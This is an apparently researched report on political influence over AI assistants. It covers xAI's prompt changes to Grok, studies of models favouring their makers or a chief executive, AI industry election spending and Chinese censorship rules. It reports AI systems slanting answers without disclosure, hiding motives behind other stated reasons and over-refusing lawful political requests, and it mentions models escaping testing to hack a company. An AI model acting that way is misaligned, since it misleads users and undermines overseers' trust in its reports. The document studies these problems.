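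To label a sponsored source, the provider has to know who paid for it. NPR could not find the operators of the Kalamazoo Beacon after contacting candidates and party officials, and an automated system is unlikely to do better. Labelling only sites with known sponsors could even favour those with undisclosed sponsors, since users might assume an unlabelled source is independent.

A label attached to a web address also disappears when another site reprints the article. Most of the Chinese state-media text in training data, for example, came from pages outside the known government and news sites. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* found that AI search tools cited copied and syndicated versions of articles and sometimes invented links.

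Someone also has to decide which ties to label. A product-review site may earn a commission on each sale, a newspaper may belong to a businessman with interests before the government, and a think tank may depend on a few donors. Users will probably stop reading the labels if the assistant labels every tie. But if it labels only some, the provider has to make a political choice each time or buy that choice from a rating company such as NewsGuard, which has its own products to sell. The provider might also have ties to the sources it labels.

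Users might also overlook the labels or draw the wrong conclusion from them. About half the people in the experiment by Tang and colleagues overlooked a "Sponsored" link below the reply. From a label beside a citation, users can learn who funded the page, but not how much of the answer came from it or whether the assistant left out a competing explanation because the page did. If a sponsor's text has reached the model through training, the answer contains no citation to label.

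## An owner's changes to a political assistant: Grok

An assistant's owner can change its instructions directly, while a sponsor who publishes web pages depends on assistants finding them. The best documented example of an owner doing so is Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI launched in November 2023 and Musk presents as an alternative to left-leaning chatbots. Grok has its own app and also answers questions on X, Musk's social network, where users can tag it under someone else's post to ask whether the post is accurate. Everyone who reads the thread can see the reply. xAI has blamed Grok's instructions for three episodes in 2025.

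### February to July 2025

The first episode concerned criticism of Musk. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes how users asked Grok in February who spread the most misinformation, and asked to see its reasoning. They found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed the change. Fortune (2025) reports that he blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not asked anyone at xAI for confirmation. He also said that Musk was not involved. xAI removed the line after users pointed it out. The instruction is a clear case of steering by omission, since Grok could follow it without saying anything false.

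On 14 May, Grok began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to questions about baseball, animals and taxes. There is no evidence of such a genocide, but Musk and Trump had promoted the claim. One user who asked about a pitcher's pay got a reply that did not mention baseball. The reply called the claim "highly debated" and noted that South African courts had rejected it, so it drew attention to the subject without endorsing the claim.

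xAI stated that someone had modified the prompt without authorisation to make Grok give "a specific response on a political topic", according to IT-Online. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that this person got around the company's review process. xAI did not name the person or release the instruction, as *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* points out. Grok told users that it had orders to accept the claim as real, but models can invent such accounts. The company promised stricter reviews and constant monitoring, and began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

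In June, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and asked X users for politically incorrect facts to train it on. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI added two instructions to the published prompt. The first told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and the second told it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler as the person to deal with "anti-white hate", repeated antisemitic claims about Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the second instruction that day, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

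The explanations that followed are hard to reconcile. Musk first said that Grok had been too compliant with users. xAI then blamed an update to software upstream of the bot. The update had been active for 16 hours and was "independent of the underlying language model", according to a statement quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). It had introduced other instructions, such as to match the tone of the post and not be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". But on 12 July, Musk wrote that hours of work on the system prompt had not solved the problem, because there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", meaning in the underlying model. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* reproduces the post.

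Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, quotes a similar objection from Ian Bicking, who argued that a reworded prompt could not push other companies' models into Nazism. Most likely, the instructions set off behaviour that xAI's training had failed to prevent.

The last episode began with the release of Grok 4 on 9 July. When users asked it about controversial subjects, it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering. AFP confirmed this by asking about colonising Mars, and Grok gave Musk's opinion as its main response. When the researcher Jeremy Howard asked which side it supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict, it again looked up Musk's posts first. On the New York mayoral election, it checked the polls and then Musk's posts, but found nothing relevant in the posts.

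Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon's Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) called these searches the "real smoking gun". xAI said the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions and that xAI had made it, so it searched for what the company or Musk thought. xAI added a line requiring answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis". If xAI's explanation is right, nobody had told Grok to consult its owner, so the searches would be a slant toward the owner but not steering, which has to be deliberate.

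### How far the answers moved

The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how the Times measured these changes. Reporters put 41 political questions from NORC to Grok through its API, the connection that lets outside software use a model. They repeated the questions with the different system prompts that xAI had used over time, which roughly recreated earlier versions of Grok.

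By 11 July, the answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A version for businesses, which did not use the public prompt, gave more neutral answers. This suggests that the prompt caused much of the rightward lean, but the leftward shift suggests that xAI could not control the effect precisely.

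Some changes closely followed Musk's complaints. Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) recounts how Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer became low fertility rates, one of his concerns. Grok 3 also changed on climate. In Scientific American's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points*, the climate scientist Andrew Dessler said it was bringing up familiar denialist arguments that earlier versions had not promoted.

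However, Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* noted in May that Grok often contradicted Musk on immigration and transgender issues. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* reports that in a study of models released by late summer 2025, Americans judged Grok's answers the most left-wing. That result is compatible with the Times analysis because the study used its own short system prompt instead of the one on X. It may have tested a left-leaning model that xAI's prompt then pushed to the right.

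### Grok in 2026

xAI made political bluntness a selling point for Grok 4.20, which it began releasing in early 2026. Musk praised it as the only AI that doesn't equivocate when someone asks whether America is on stolen land. It answered "No", while ChatGPT and Claude answered yes and Gemini called the matter complex. A company spokesperson told Fox News that Grok was "the only non-woke AI in existence" and that xAI had engineered it "to pursue maximum truth".

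By May 2026, SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, owned Grok and was training Grok 5. It listed Grok among its applications in a filing for investors. Grok's regulatory trouble abroad that year concerned illegal content, including images, not its politics. *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma* (Branch, 2026) describes how French authorities searched X's Paris offices in February.

Outside tests from 2026 gave differing results. Schaul (2026) tested several models for the Washington Post in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* Vetto, which makes AI benchmarks, had a simulated user hold long conversations with five models, and a panel of four models judged whether the five stayed neutral. 林 (2026) reports in *AI也有政黨傾向？* that the research team Convovo asked Grok and GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in American congressional and governors' races.

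| Test | Task | Result for Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Schaul, June | Answer policy questions in at most 30 words | More right-leaning answers than any other model, but wholly left-leaning ones were more common still |
| Vetto | Stay neutral over 26 to 30 messages | Grok 4.3 came first with a 72% pass rate, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 with 57% |
| Convovo, October | Name one candidate in each of 479 races, three times | Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 91.7% of its picks between the two main parties |

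The results don't necessarily conflict, because the tasks are very different. A model can stay neutral in a long conversation and still strongly favor one party when a researcher forbids it to hedge. Convovo's figure also leaves out 375 refusals, and Republicans made up about two-thirds of all 1,437 answers. GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97.4% of its own two-party picks, so a lopsided result doesn't prove that an owner ordered it. The ordinary Grok and ChatGPT apps refused to answer the question.

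When Convovo turned off web search and listed the candidates' names and parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races. The lack of web search may explain much of this, but Convovo made both changes at once, so it is unclear which one caused the refusals.

A year earlier, *Grok Recommends Voting Democrat When Given Sample Ballots* (2025), from the conservative site PJ Media, described screenshots in which Grok recommended a straight Democratic ticket in Virginia. Screenshots are weak evidence, but together with the Convovo result they suggest that Grok's voting advice can differ sharply between versions and settings.

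### What a published prompt reveals

Publishing the prompts helped outsiders trace changes in Grok's instructions. The Verge reported the two new instructions on 7 July 2025, a day before the antisemitic posts. On the morning of 8 July, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) linked users' complaints to specific wording in the prompts. Willison could also check what xAI had changed after the searches for Musk's posts. *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) compared eight companies that November and found that only xAI and Anthropic published their leading assistants' prompts. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its apps but not its API, and it leaves out descriptions of the assistant's tools.

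But readers can't tell whether a published prompt is the one in use. The line about offending "people who are politically correct", which xAI blamed for the July posts, had never appeared in the published files. The lines in the public prompt that seemed most likely to have caused the posts may therefore not have been responsible. xAI updated the files by hand, and Willison recommended in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the company publish every new prompt automatically.

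Asking the assistant for its prompt is not a reliable check either. Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version, failed to provide its prompt when a user asked for it. Willison could not tell whether xAI had blocked the request or the app had a display fault. Even when text did appear, it might have come from a web search for the ordinary Grok 4 prompt.

Grok may also receive instructions that nobody outside xAI has seen. Convovo added no system prompt, yet each request to Grok contained about 1,240 extra tokens that the researchers could not read or remove. These may have been harmless directions for using the search tool. In 2025, xAI's public files included text that the company adds to API requests, but Convovo could not check whether the extra tokens matched it.

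Even a complete and current prompt would reveal little about training. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* notes that xAI discloses little about its training data or how it shapes the model's behaviour. Musk had asked for "politically incorrect" facts, and some of the replies were false, including a claim that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. The published files can't show whether xAI trained Grok on any of these replies. If it did, their influence would remain even after the company deleted every political line from the prompt.

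### The comparison with a newspaper

A newspaper's owner can choose an editor who will follow the paper's political line, and Musk's defenders could claim the same freedom for an AI company. Every provider has to choose training data and instructions, and Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* accepts that developers can't eliminate political bias entirely. Musk has announced his aims and collected training material in public. Users who think other assistants lean left may reasonably want an alternative, and they have some evidence for their view. The model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers to Schaul.

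The editorial-line defence does not cover the February and May changes, because xAI disowned both as contrary to its own policies and values. The February instruction also went well beyond setting a general outlook, because it shielded the owner from criticism. A newspaper that told its reporters to ignore every source critical of its owner would embarrass many readers who share its politics.

The defence is stronger for the July instructions, since xAI published them and Musk had made his aim clear. But xAI also describes Grok as politically neutral and "maximally truth-seeking". Musk may see no contradiction, because someone who believes that other models distort the truth in a left-wing direction will regard a move to the right as a correction. That belief is politically contested, however, and a user who takes the promise of neutrality literally has no reason to read the answers as editorials.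 A later section discusses whether such a mismatch amounts to deception in law.

Newspapers also usually separate opinion from news, while Grok checks facts and gives opinions in the same voice. The July instruction to treat media viewpoints as biased included the words "No need to repeat this to the user". This may only have been meant to keep replies short, but it kept users from learning of the assumption unless they looked for the prompt on GitHub. People who buy a newspaper have at least chosen it, whereas many who read Grok's verdict under a post on X did not choose Grok and may never have heard of Musk's plans for it.

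Ceren Budak, a researcher at the University of Michigan, told Schaul that companies should make their value systems clear so that users know what they are using. Gab, a right-wing social network, already does this for its assistant Arya, which it describes as built on "Christian values and conservative principles". But in Schaul's test, Arya gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. An AI company can't check every answer against its values before users see it, as an editor can check an article against the paper's line, so a statement of those values is a poor guide to what the assistant will write.

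## The provider's own interests: company loyalty, licences and political donations

xAI told Grok to ignore sources critical of Musk, but a company doesn't have to give an instruction for its assistant's answers to favour it. Some models answer slightly differently when a question names the company that made them, although nobody asked them to. Providers also have money and contracts at stake in politics. They and their leaders pay for campaigns over AI law, they license news from publishers, and Meta took on a conservative activist as an adviser to settle a lawsuit. Researchers have measured models' favouritism in forecasts and career advice. There is almost no evidence on whether the donations, licences or settlement have changed any answers.

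### Forecasts that change with the company named

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) gave models questions that were identical except for a company's name. In one task, a user thinking of investing in an AI company (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek or xAI) asks how likely the AI bubble is to pop in the next five years. The chance of an industry-wide crash should be about the same whichever company the user names, and a low estimate makes the investment look safer.

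In another task, the user shares a post by Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of language models, that tags one of the six companies. The user asks how likely any company is to use language models to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, by 2035. A high probability is good news for the tagged company. Each model gave 21,000 answers per task. The table shows how each model's average forecast changed when the question named its own maker instead of another company.

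| Model | Chance that the bubble pops | Chance of AGI through language models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.3 points lower | Slightly higher, mostly in one of three wordings |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6.5 points lower | 3.2 points higher |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.2 points lower | Higher by a similar amount to Opus 4.7 |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | No bias toward OpenAI | No bias toward OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2 points higher | 3.9 points lower |

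The Claude models favoured Anthropic in both tasks, while Gemini leaned slightly against Google. The bubble results may not reflect company loyalty, because a model might read the question as asking whether the named company is a good investment. That explanation doesn't work for the AGI task, which asks about any company and mentions the maker only in a tag.

A third task more closely resembles how an assistant might slant a political answer. The user has an interesting job at one AI company and a better-paid but duller offer from another, and asks only for relevant research papers with two-sentence summaries. All the Claude models described the research as more supportive of leaving when the offer came from Anthropic than when the user would be leaving Anthropic. One paper argues that employees can reshape a dull job into a more meaningful one. When Anthropic was making the offer, Claude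 Fable 5 cited this paper in 50% of answers, compared with 15% when Anthropic was the current employer, and its summaries of the paper favoured leaving more. The user would have received real papers and plausible summaries, but the selection depended on which company made the offer.

OpenAI's models showed a possible company bias only when they worked as graders. Betley and colleagues gave coding agents a file of answers to grade, all from one model but labelled with the names of different models. OpenAI's agent Codex preferred answers labelled as GPT-4o on general questions, though not on mathematical proofs. Anthropic's Claude Code preferred those labelled as Claude Opus 3 on both. The bias disappeared when the researchers told the agents to load the questions and answers without the labels, but someone who asks an assistant about its own maker can't hide the name in this way.

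### How often the models acknowledged the conflict

An assistant could partly make up for this bias by telling the user about it. Betley and colleagues used another model to check for such disclosure in the answers and in the reasoning written before them, which was mostly summarised. They could not tell whether any single answer was biased, because the bias appears only in the averages. They therefore estimated how many answers must have been biased to produce the gap and assumed, in the models' favour, that these were the answers with the most open reasoning.

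In the bubble task, Claude's reasoning often included a remark such as "I work for Anthropic, which creates a conflict of interest here". It almost never acknowledged that the conflict had affected the forecast, and in a significant share of the biased cases it did not mention a conflict at all. In the AGI task, the reasoning and answers usually did not mention one. Gemini's reasoning in the bubble task sometimes discussed Google's strengths and risks, so a reader could have worked out that the company's name mattered.

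In the job task, most models mentioned a possible bias less than 1% of the time. Claude Fable 5 mentioned one in 54.6% of its answers when Anthropic was making the offer, which is also when its bias was largest. Such a disclaimer is better than none, but a user who reads it still has a slanted list of papers and no way to know what is missing from it.

These biases are slant rather than steering, since there is no sign Anthropic intended them. The document Anthropic uses to train Claude's character describes the company's mission and Claude's importance to its commercial success, and Betley and colleagues suggest that training on such passages might have led Claude to favour the company. Under the same document, Claude should not privilege Anthropic's interests when helping users. OpenAI's equivalent document bars its models from treating revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself. This is consistent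 with the weaker bias in those models, but nobody has tested whether either document is the cause.

The results are a poor basis for ranking companies. The researchers developed most of the tasks on Claude, so their choice of tasks partly favoured ones where Claude showed a bias. People who use the Claude app may also see less bias than the researchers did. In a separate task, where models skewed estimates so that money would go to a good cause, adding the app's system prompt often greatly reduced the bias. None of the tasks was about a law, a party or a candidate.

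### Favouring whoever the model reports to

A business customer can also lead a model to favour someone's interests, perhaps without meaning to. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) asked eight models to advise a fictional company on how much to spend on research or marketing. The chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. The forecast was just above that target in half of the trials and $30,000 below it in the other half, where cutting the spending could secure the bonus. The system prompt told every model to be objective. It also told some that they reported to the chief executive, and others that they reported to the board or an outside auditor.

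When the bonus was at risk, models recommended cutting a further 8.1% of the budget if they reported to the chief executive, 4.3% if they reported to the auditor and 3.5% if they reported to the board. Any adviser might reasonably react to a missed target, so the evidence of loyalty is the gap between these figures. The gap between the chief executive and the auditor falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but a follow-up gave a clearer result. Models that reported to the chief executive cut 12.2 points more when the chief executive's bonus was at risk, and only 4.2 points more when another executive's was.

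In one trial, the model calculated in its reasoning that cutting the programme would secure the bonus, and noted that the bonus should not drive the decision. It then recommended the cut to the chief executive, citing other reasons and not mentioning the bonus.

Three of the eight models, from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, showed no significant effect. (One of the two researchers works at Google DeepMind.) All three are older, smaller models, so the result is weak evidence about those companies' current assistants. The experiment also tested loyalty to a fictional boss rather than to a model's maker, so it is more relevant to a trade association or campaign that builds an assistant on someone else's model. Two sentences telling such an assistant whom it reports to might be enough to bias its advice, although So and Imas tested only business decisions.

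### Political spending by AI companies and their leaders

In 2026, AI companies and their leaders spent heavily on elections to get the laws they wanted. Much of the money went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and the couple Anna Brockman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Anthropic is a major backer of the other network, Public First, which favours stricter safeguards.

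The networks' biggest fight was over the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost to another candidate who had campaigned on AI safety.

Published totals for the midterms differ because they count different things. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress, according to a tracker that Stan cites. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts donations from AI companies, executives and investors at more than $180 million. That total covers both camps and includes gifts to groups that need not name their donors. White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) gives a larger figure, $250 million, which also includes the cryptocurrency industry. Companies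 also lobby between elections, and the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports a spike in the third quarter of 2026.

Anthropic's own donations went to Public First Action, a nonprofit that Axios (2026) describes as tied to three super PACs. Anthropic (2026) gave it $20 million in February and another $20 million in July, on condition that the group does not use the money to influence any candidate's election. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) had instead described the February gift as money for candidates. The condition limits how the group can spend Anthropic's money, but a gift that pays for its public education work can free other donors' money for campaigns. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million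 of his own money to the Public First network.

No published test shows whether any of this spending has affected what ChatGPT or Claude tells users about AI regulation. A company's lobbyists and the people who train its models may never discuss the subject. The forecasting results suggest that users should also worry about companies that support regulation, since Claude was the model that favoured its maker in those tests, and Anthropic is spending money in support of AI safety laws.

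### Publisher licences and Meta's settlement with Robby Starbuck

OpenAI pays news publishers for the right to use their articles. Its partners include the Associated Press, the Financial Times, the Guardian, Axel Springer (which owns Politico) and News Corp (which owns the Wall Street Journal and the New York Post). The Journal reported in 2024 that News Corp's contract could be worth more than $250 million over five years. These outlets differ in their politics, so an assistant that relied more on its licensed partners could acquire a political slant that depended on which publishers its provider had signed.

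Some evidence suggests that an assistant can rely heavily on a licensed outlet. The Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, found in early 2026 that ChatGPT used the Guardian as a source in more than half of its answers to a set of news questions. But the Guardian's articles are also free to read, which makes them easy for any assistant to find. To separate the effect of licensing from that of free access, a researcher would need to compare citations before and after a contract, or between assistants with and without one. The Columbia Journalism Review's test of eight AI search tools found that a licence did not guarantee that an assistant would correctly identify a publisher's articles.

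Robby Starbuck, an American activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued Meta in April 2025 because its AI assistant had falsely linked him to the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Meta settled that August, and Starbuck became an adviser on reducing ideological and political bias in its AI. In a joint statement, Meta and Starbuck praised the company's progress but gave no measurements.

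Starbuck had a legitimate complaint about false statements. But advising on bias is a much wider role, and Meta gave it to a person with strong political commitments in order to end a lawsuit. His advice might still have made the assistant fairer, given the evidence that several models lean left. Comparing Meta AI's answers from before and after August 2025 would not show whether it did, because Meta has also changed its models and faced government pressure.

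| Arrangement | Public | Not public | Measured effect on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political donations | Super PAC donors and spending; gifts that companies announce | Many donors to nonprofits; whether policy staff have any say in training or system prompts | None |
| Publisher licences | The partners' names; some reported prices | Most contract terms, including any on how prominently an assistant shows the publisher | Counts of citations, which do not isolate the licence |
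| Starbuck settlement | His role as adviser; the joint statement | Any payment; what he advised; what Meta changed | None |

Donation records also have gaps where the law requires disclosure. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an investigation that found the super PAC network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules.

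### A bill that the provider is paying to defeat

Suppose a state is considering a bill that would make developers of the most powerful AI models publish safety plans, hire outside auditors and pay fines for violations. The company behind a popular assistant has given $10 million to the campaign against it. A user asks the assistant whether to support the bill, and it replies:

> The bill addresses real risks, and many people share its goals. But audits are costly, which could be hard on smaller developers, and companies may face different rules in every state. Many people in the industry would prefer one national standard. It's unclear whether a state law is the right tool.

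This invented reply contains no obvious falsehood. It emphasises smaller developers, although the bill would cover few of them, and leaves out what the audits might catch and what happens if Congress never passes a national standard. The case for national rules is also a real campaign message. *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026) describes how a super PAC funded by OpenAI's president is paying to override state AI laws. An honest assistant might also find the case for national rules persuasive, so the user can't tell from the reply whether the company's interest influenced it.

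A lawyer in the same position would owe the client a duty of loyalty. In most of the United States, a lawyer who was personally funding the campaign against a bill could advise a client on it only after explaining the conflict and getting the client's informed consent, and sometimes not even then. Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that AI developers owe their regular users similar duties. A fiduciary is someone who exercises judgement over another person's important interests and has undertaken, openly or by implication, to act for that person. On this view, a developer undertakes to act for users by building an assistant that presents itself as doing so and invites them to rely on it.

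Lange mainly discusses companies that want to keep users engaged, but the duty of loyalty, as he defines it, covers any interest of the company's own. Fiduciary law provides an order of remedies, which would apply to the bill as follows:

1. Eliminate the conflict if possible. The company stops funding the campaign.
2. If it can't, neutralise the conflict. The company keeps its lobbyists away from training and system prompts, records the reasons for changes that affect answers about AI law, and lets independent reviewers check them.
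3. If neither is possible, cease the conflicted activity. The assistant stops advising on this bill and directs the user to the bill's text and to advocates on each side.

The duty of candour requires the company to tell users what they need to know to protect their interests. Lange argues that a warning at sign-up is not enough for a persistent tendency such as flattery, because people forget it or assume that it doesn't apply to the current conversation. By the same reasoning, the assistant should begin its reply about the bill by stating that its maker is paying to defeat it.

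Such a statement would not satisfy the duty of loyalty. Lange compares the developer to a trustee who invests a client's money in a venture she profits from. The trustee has breached her duty even if the venture succeeds, because her judgement was conflicted. Disclosure can also be inadequate in practice, since Claude's forecasts remained biased when it mentioned its conflict of interest. So and Imas likewise found that general conflict disclosures did not eliminate the bias toward the chief executive.

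Treating providers as fiduciaries faces serious objections, which the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen raised against earlier proposals covering digital platforms in general. In Lange's summary, they argue that conflicts of interest are built into the companies' business, that courts could hardly enforce the duties at such a scale, and that the fiduciary label might displace stronger regulation. Lange responds by limiting the duties to long-term use of assistants and presenting them as an addition to regulation, which answers the last objection better than the others. Enforcement looks especially hard because Betley and colleagues needed thousands of answers to find a bias they could not identify in any single one. The limit to long-term use is also odd, because if a regular user and a first-time visitor received the same slanted reply, only the regular user would have grounds for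 complaint.

Political questions also differ from most legal work because a client usually has an identifiable interest, such as winning a case, while someone deciding whether to support a bill may be thinking mainly about other people. If loyalty meant serving the user's existing politics, the assistant would flatter the user. It seems more workable to require only that the company keep its own stake out of the answer and disclose it.

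Even the narrower duty could cover many questions, because AI companies have interests in copyright, energy, taxes and employment law. An assistant that stopped advising on all of these would be much less useful. A company that supports a safety bill also has a conflict of interest, so Claude would owe its users the same disclosure about a bill that Anthropic was spending money to pass.

Disclosures can also mislead. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's models escaped testing and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI asked the state to toughen an AI safety law it had once opposed. A notice based on OpenAI's earlier position would have been out of date. Even a user who knows the company's current position might adjust for bias in the wrong direction. Anyone who assumed that Gemini's forecasts favoured Google would make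 this mistake.

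## Governments that set terms for political answers: China and the United States

A government with power over a provider can set terms for the assistant itself, so it doesn't need to pay for web pages, as Israel did. China requires every AI service offered to the public there to keep certain political content out of its answers. In the United States, a presidential order of July 2025 requires neutrality from the models that federal agencies buy, and Missouri's attorney general has questioned four companies about their assistants' answers on Donald Trump. Chinese regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules, whereas an American company that declines the federal terms loses the federal government as a customer.

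### China's content rules and the tests behind them

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect in August 2023. Article 4 requires services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and prohibits content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity and social stability. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model through further training and report it to the authorities. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, reports that 796 services had completed the filing by the end of February 2026.

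The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, sets numerical targets for providers. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu helped draft it. The standard lists 31 risks, eight of them under the heading of socialist values.

| What the provider tests | Material | Target |
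|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | A random sample | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| The model's answers | At least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks | At least 90% of sampled answers free of every risk |
| Questions it should refuse | At least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions it should answer | At least 500, some about China's political system, image and history | At most 5% refused |

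Because of the last target, a provider can't pass by making its model refuse every question about Chinese politics. The model has to discuss the political system without producing anything on the list of risks, so the provider has a reason to train it on acceptable answers as well as refusals.

The government says it aims to promote the healthy development of AI, preserve national security and protect citizens' rights. Much of the standard covers matters that many other governments also regulate, such as discrimination, privacy and copyright. *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, describes an enforcement campaign against false information, impersonation, vulgar content and harm to minors. According to the regulator, the companies behind Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot tightened their review of training data and answers. But in its account of a similar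 campaign in 2025, the regulator also praised companies for blocking "politically sensitive" content more accurately. Reporters Without Borders' *Controlling information in the age of AI* calls the propaganda and censorship built into Chinese chatbots unavoidable and frightening.

Users in China can find out that these rules exist. The standard requires providers to publish a service's limitations and a summary of its models and algorithms. Live products must also display the model's name and its filing or registration number. The standard does not require providers to tell users when a content rule has changed a particular answer.

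### What Chinese models refuse and leave out

For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that censors had removed from social media. When the questions were in Chinese, Baichuan refused 60% of the time and DeepSeek about 36%, while the American models refused no more than 2.8%. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models.

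Some of the inaccurate responses would be easier for a user to spot than others. One identified Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate who died in detention, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. Another disputed that Wei Jingsheng was a democracy activist, saying that no official information in China described him as one. A response about internet censorship left out the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites, and said that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law. This omission is probably the hardest problem to spot, because a user who has never heard of the firewall would not know that anything is missing.

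Pan and Xu could not prove that regulation caused these differences, but their evidence suggests it did, since the Chinese models refused far less often on 30 less sensitive topics. They also tested a version of the Chinese model ChatGLM released before the 2023 rules took effect, and it refused only 10% of the time. However, a single early model is weak evidence, and Chinese training text already lacks much of what censors have deleted.

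In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test that changed only the place in each request. They asked ten models for help with lawful, peaceful political activities in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional country. When asked in English, the four main Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in the fictional country. Kimi, for example, offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but refused when the cities were Chinese and pointed the user to official channels.

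The models' refusals also depended on whether the user wanted to organise other people. Across all three settings, the Chinese models refused 54% of requests to mobilise people in support of the government and 42% of requests that only criticised it. This fits earlier research that found Chinese censors are more concerned about collective action than criticism. But a 42% refusal rate for criticism is still high, and the models weren't mistaking criticism for mobilisation. When the researchers asked them to classify the requests instead of helping with them, three of the four correctly identified 95% of the low-risk criticism as not mobilising anyone.

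The four American models in the experiment refused 23% of the requests set in China and none of those set abroad. The experiment doesn't show why, though refusing may be a reasonable precaution because organising in China can be dangerous for the user. China's rules therefore can't be the only reason models treat requests set in China differently, but the gap was much larger for the Chinese models.

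Refusal rates alone can also mislead. The Chinese models deflected in 23% of their answers to the political requests in Chinese and 2% in English, for instance by redirecting the user or giving heavily qualified help. Someone who counted only refusals would record those answers as help. The models' reluctance also depends on the subject. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found refusal rates of 2.5% for DeepSeek in English, 2.7% for DeepSeek in Chinese and 3.9% for GPT-4.1 across a wide range of social issues. DeepSeek's refusals were concentrated on topics that are sensitive in China, so someone who asks it what rent control does would probably notice nothing unusual.

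### The US government's evaluation

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US Department of Commerce compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that, on one set of questions, 5% of DeepSeek V3.1's answers in English and 12% in Chinese matched the party's misleading claims.

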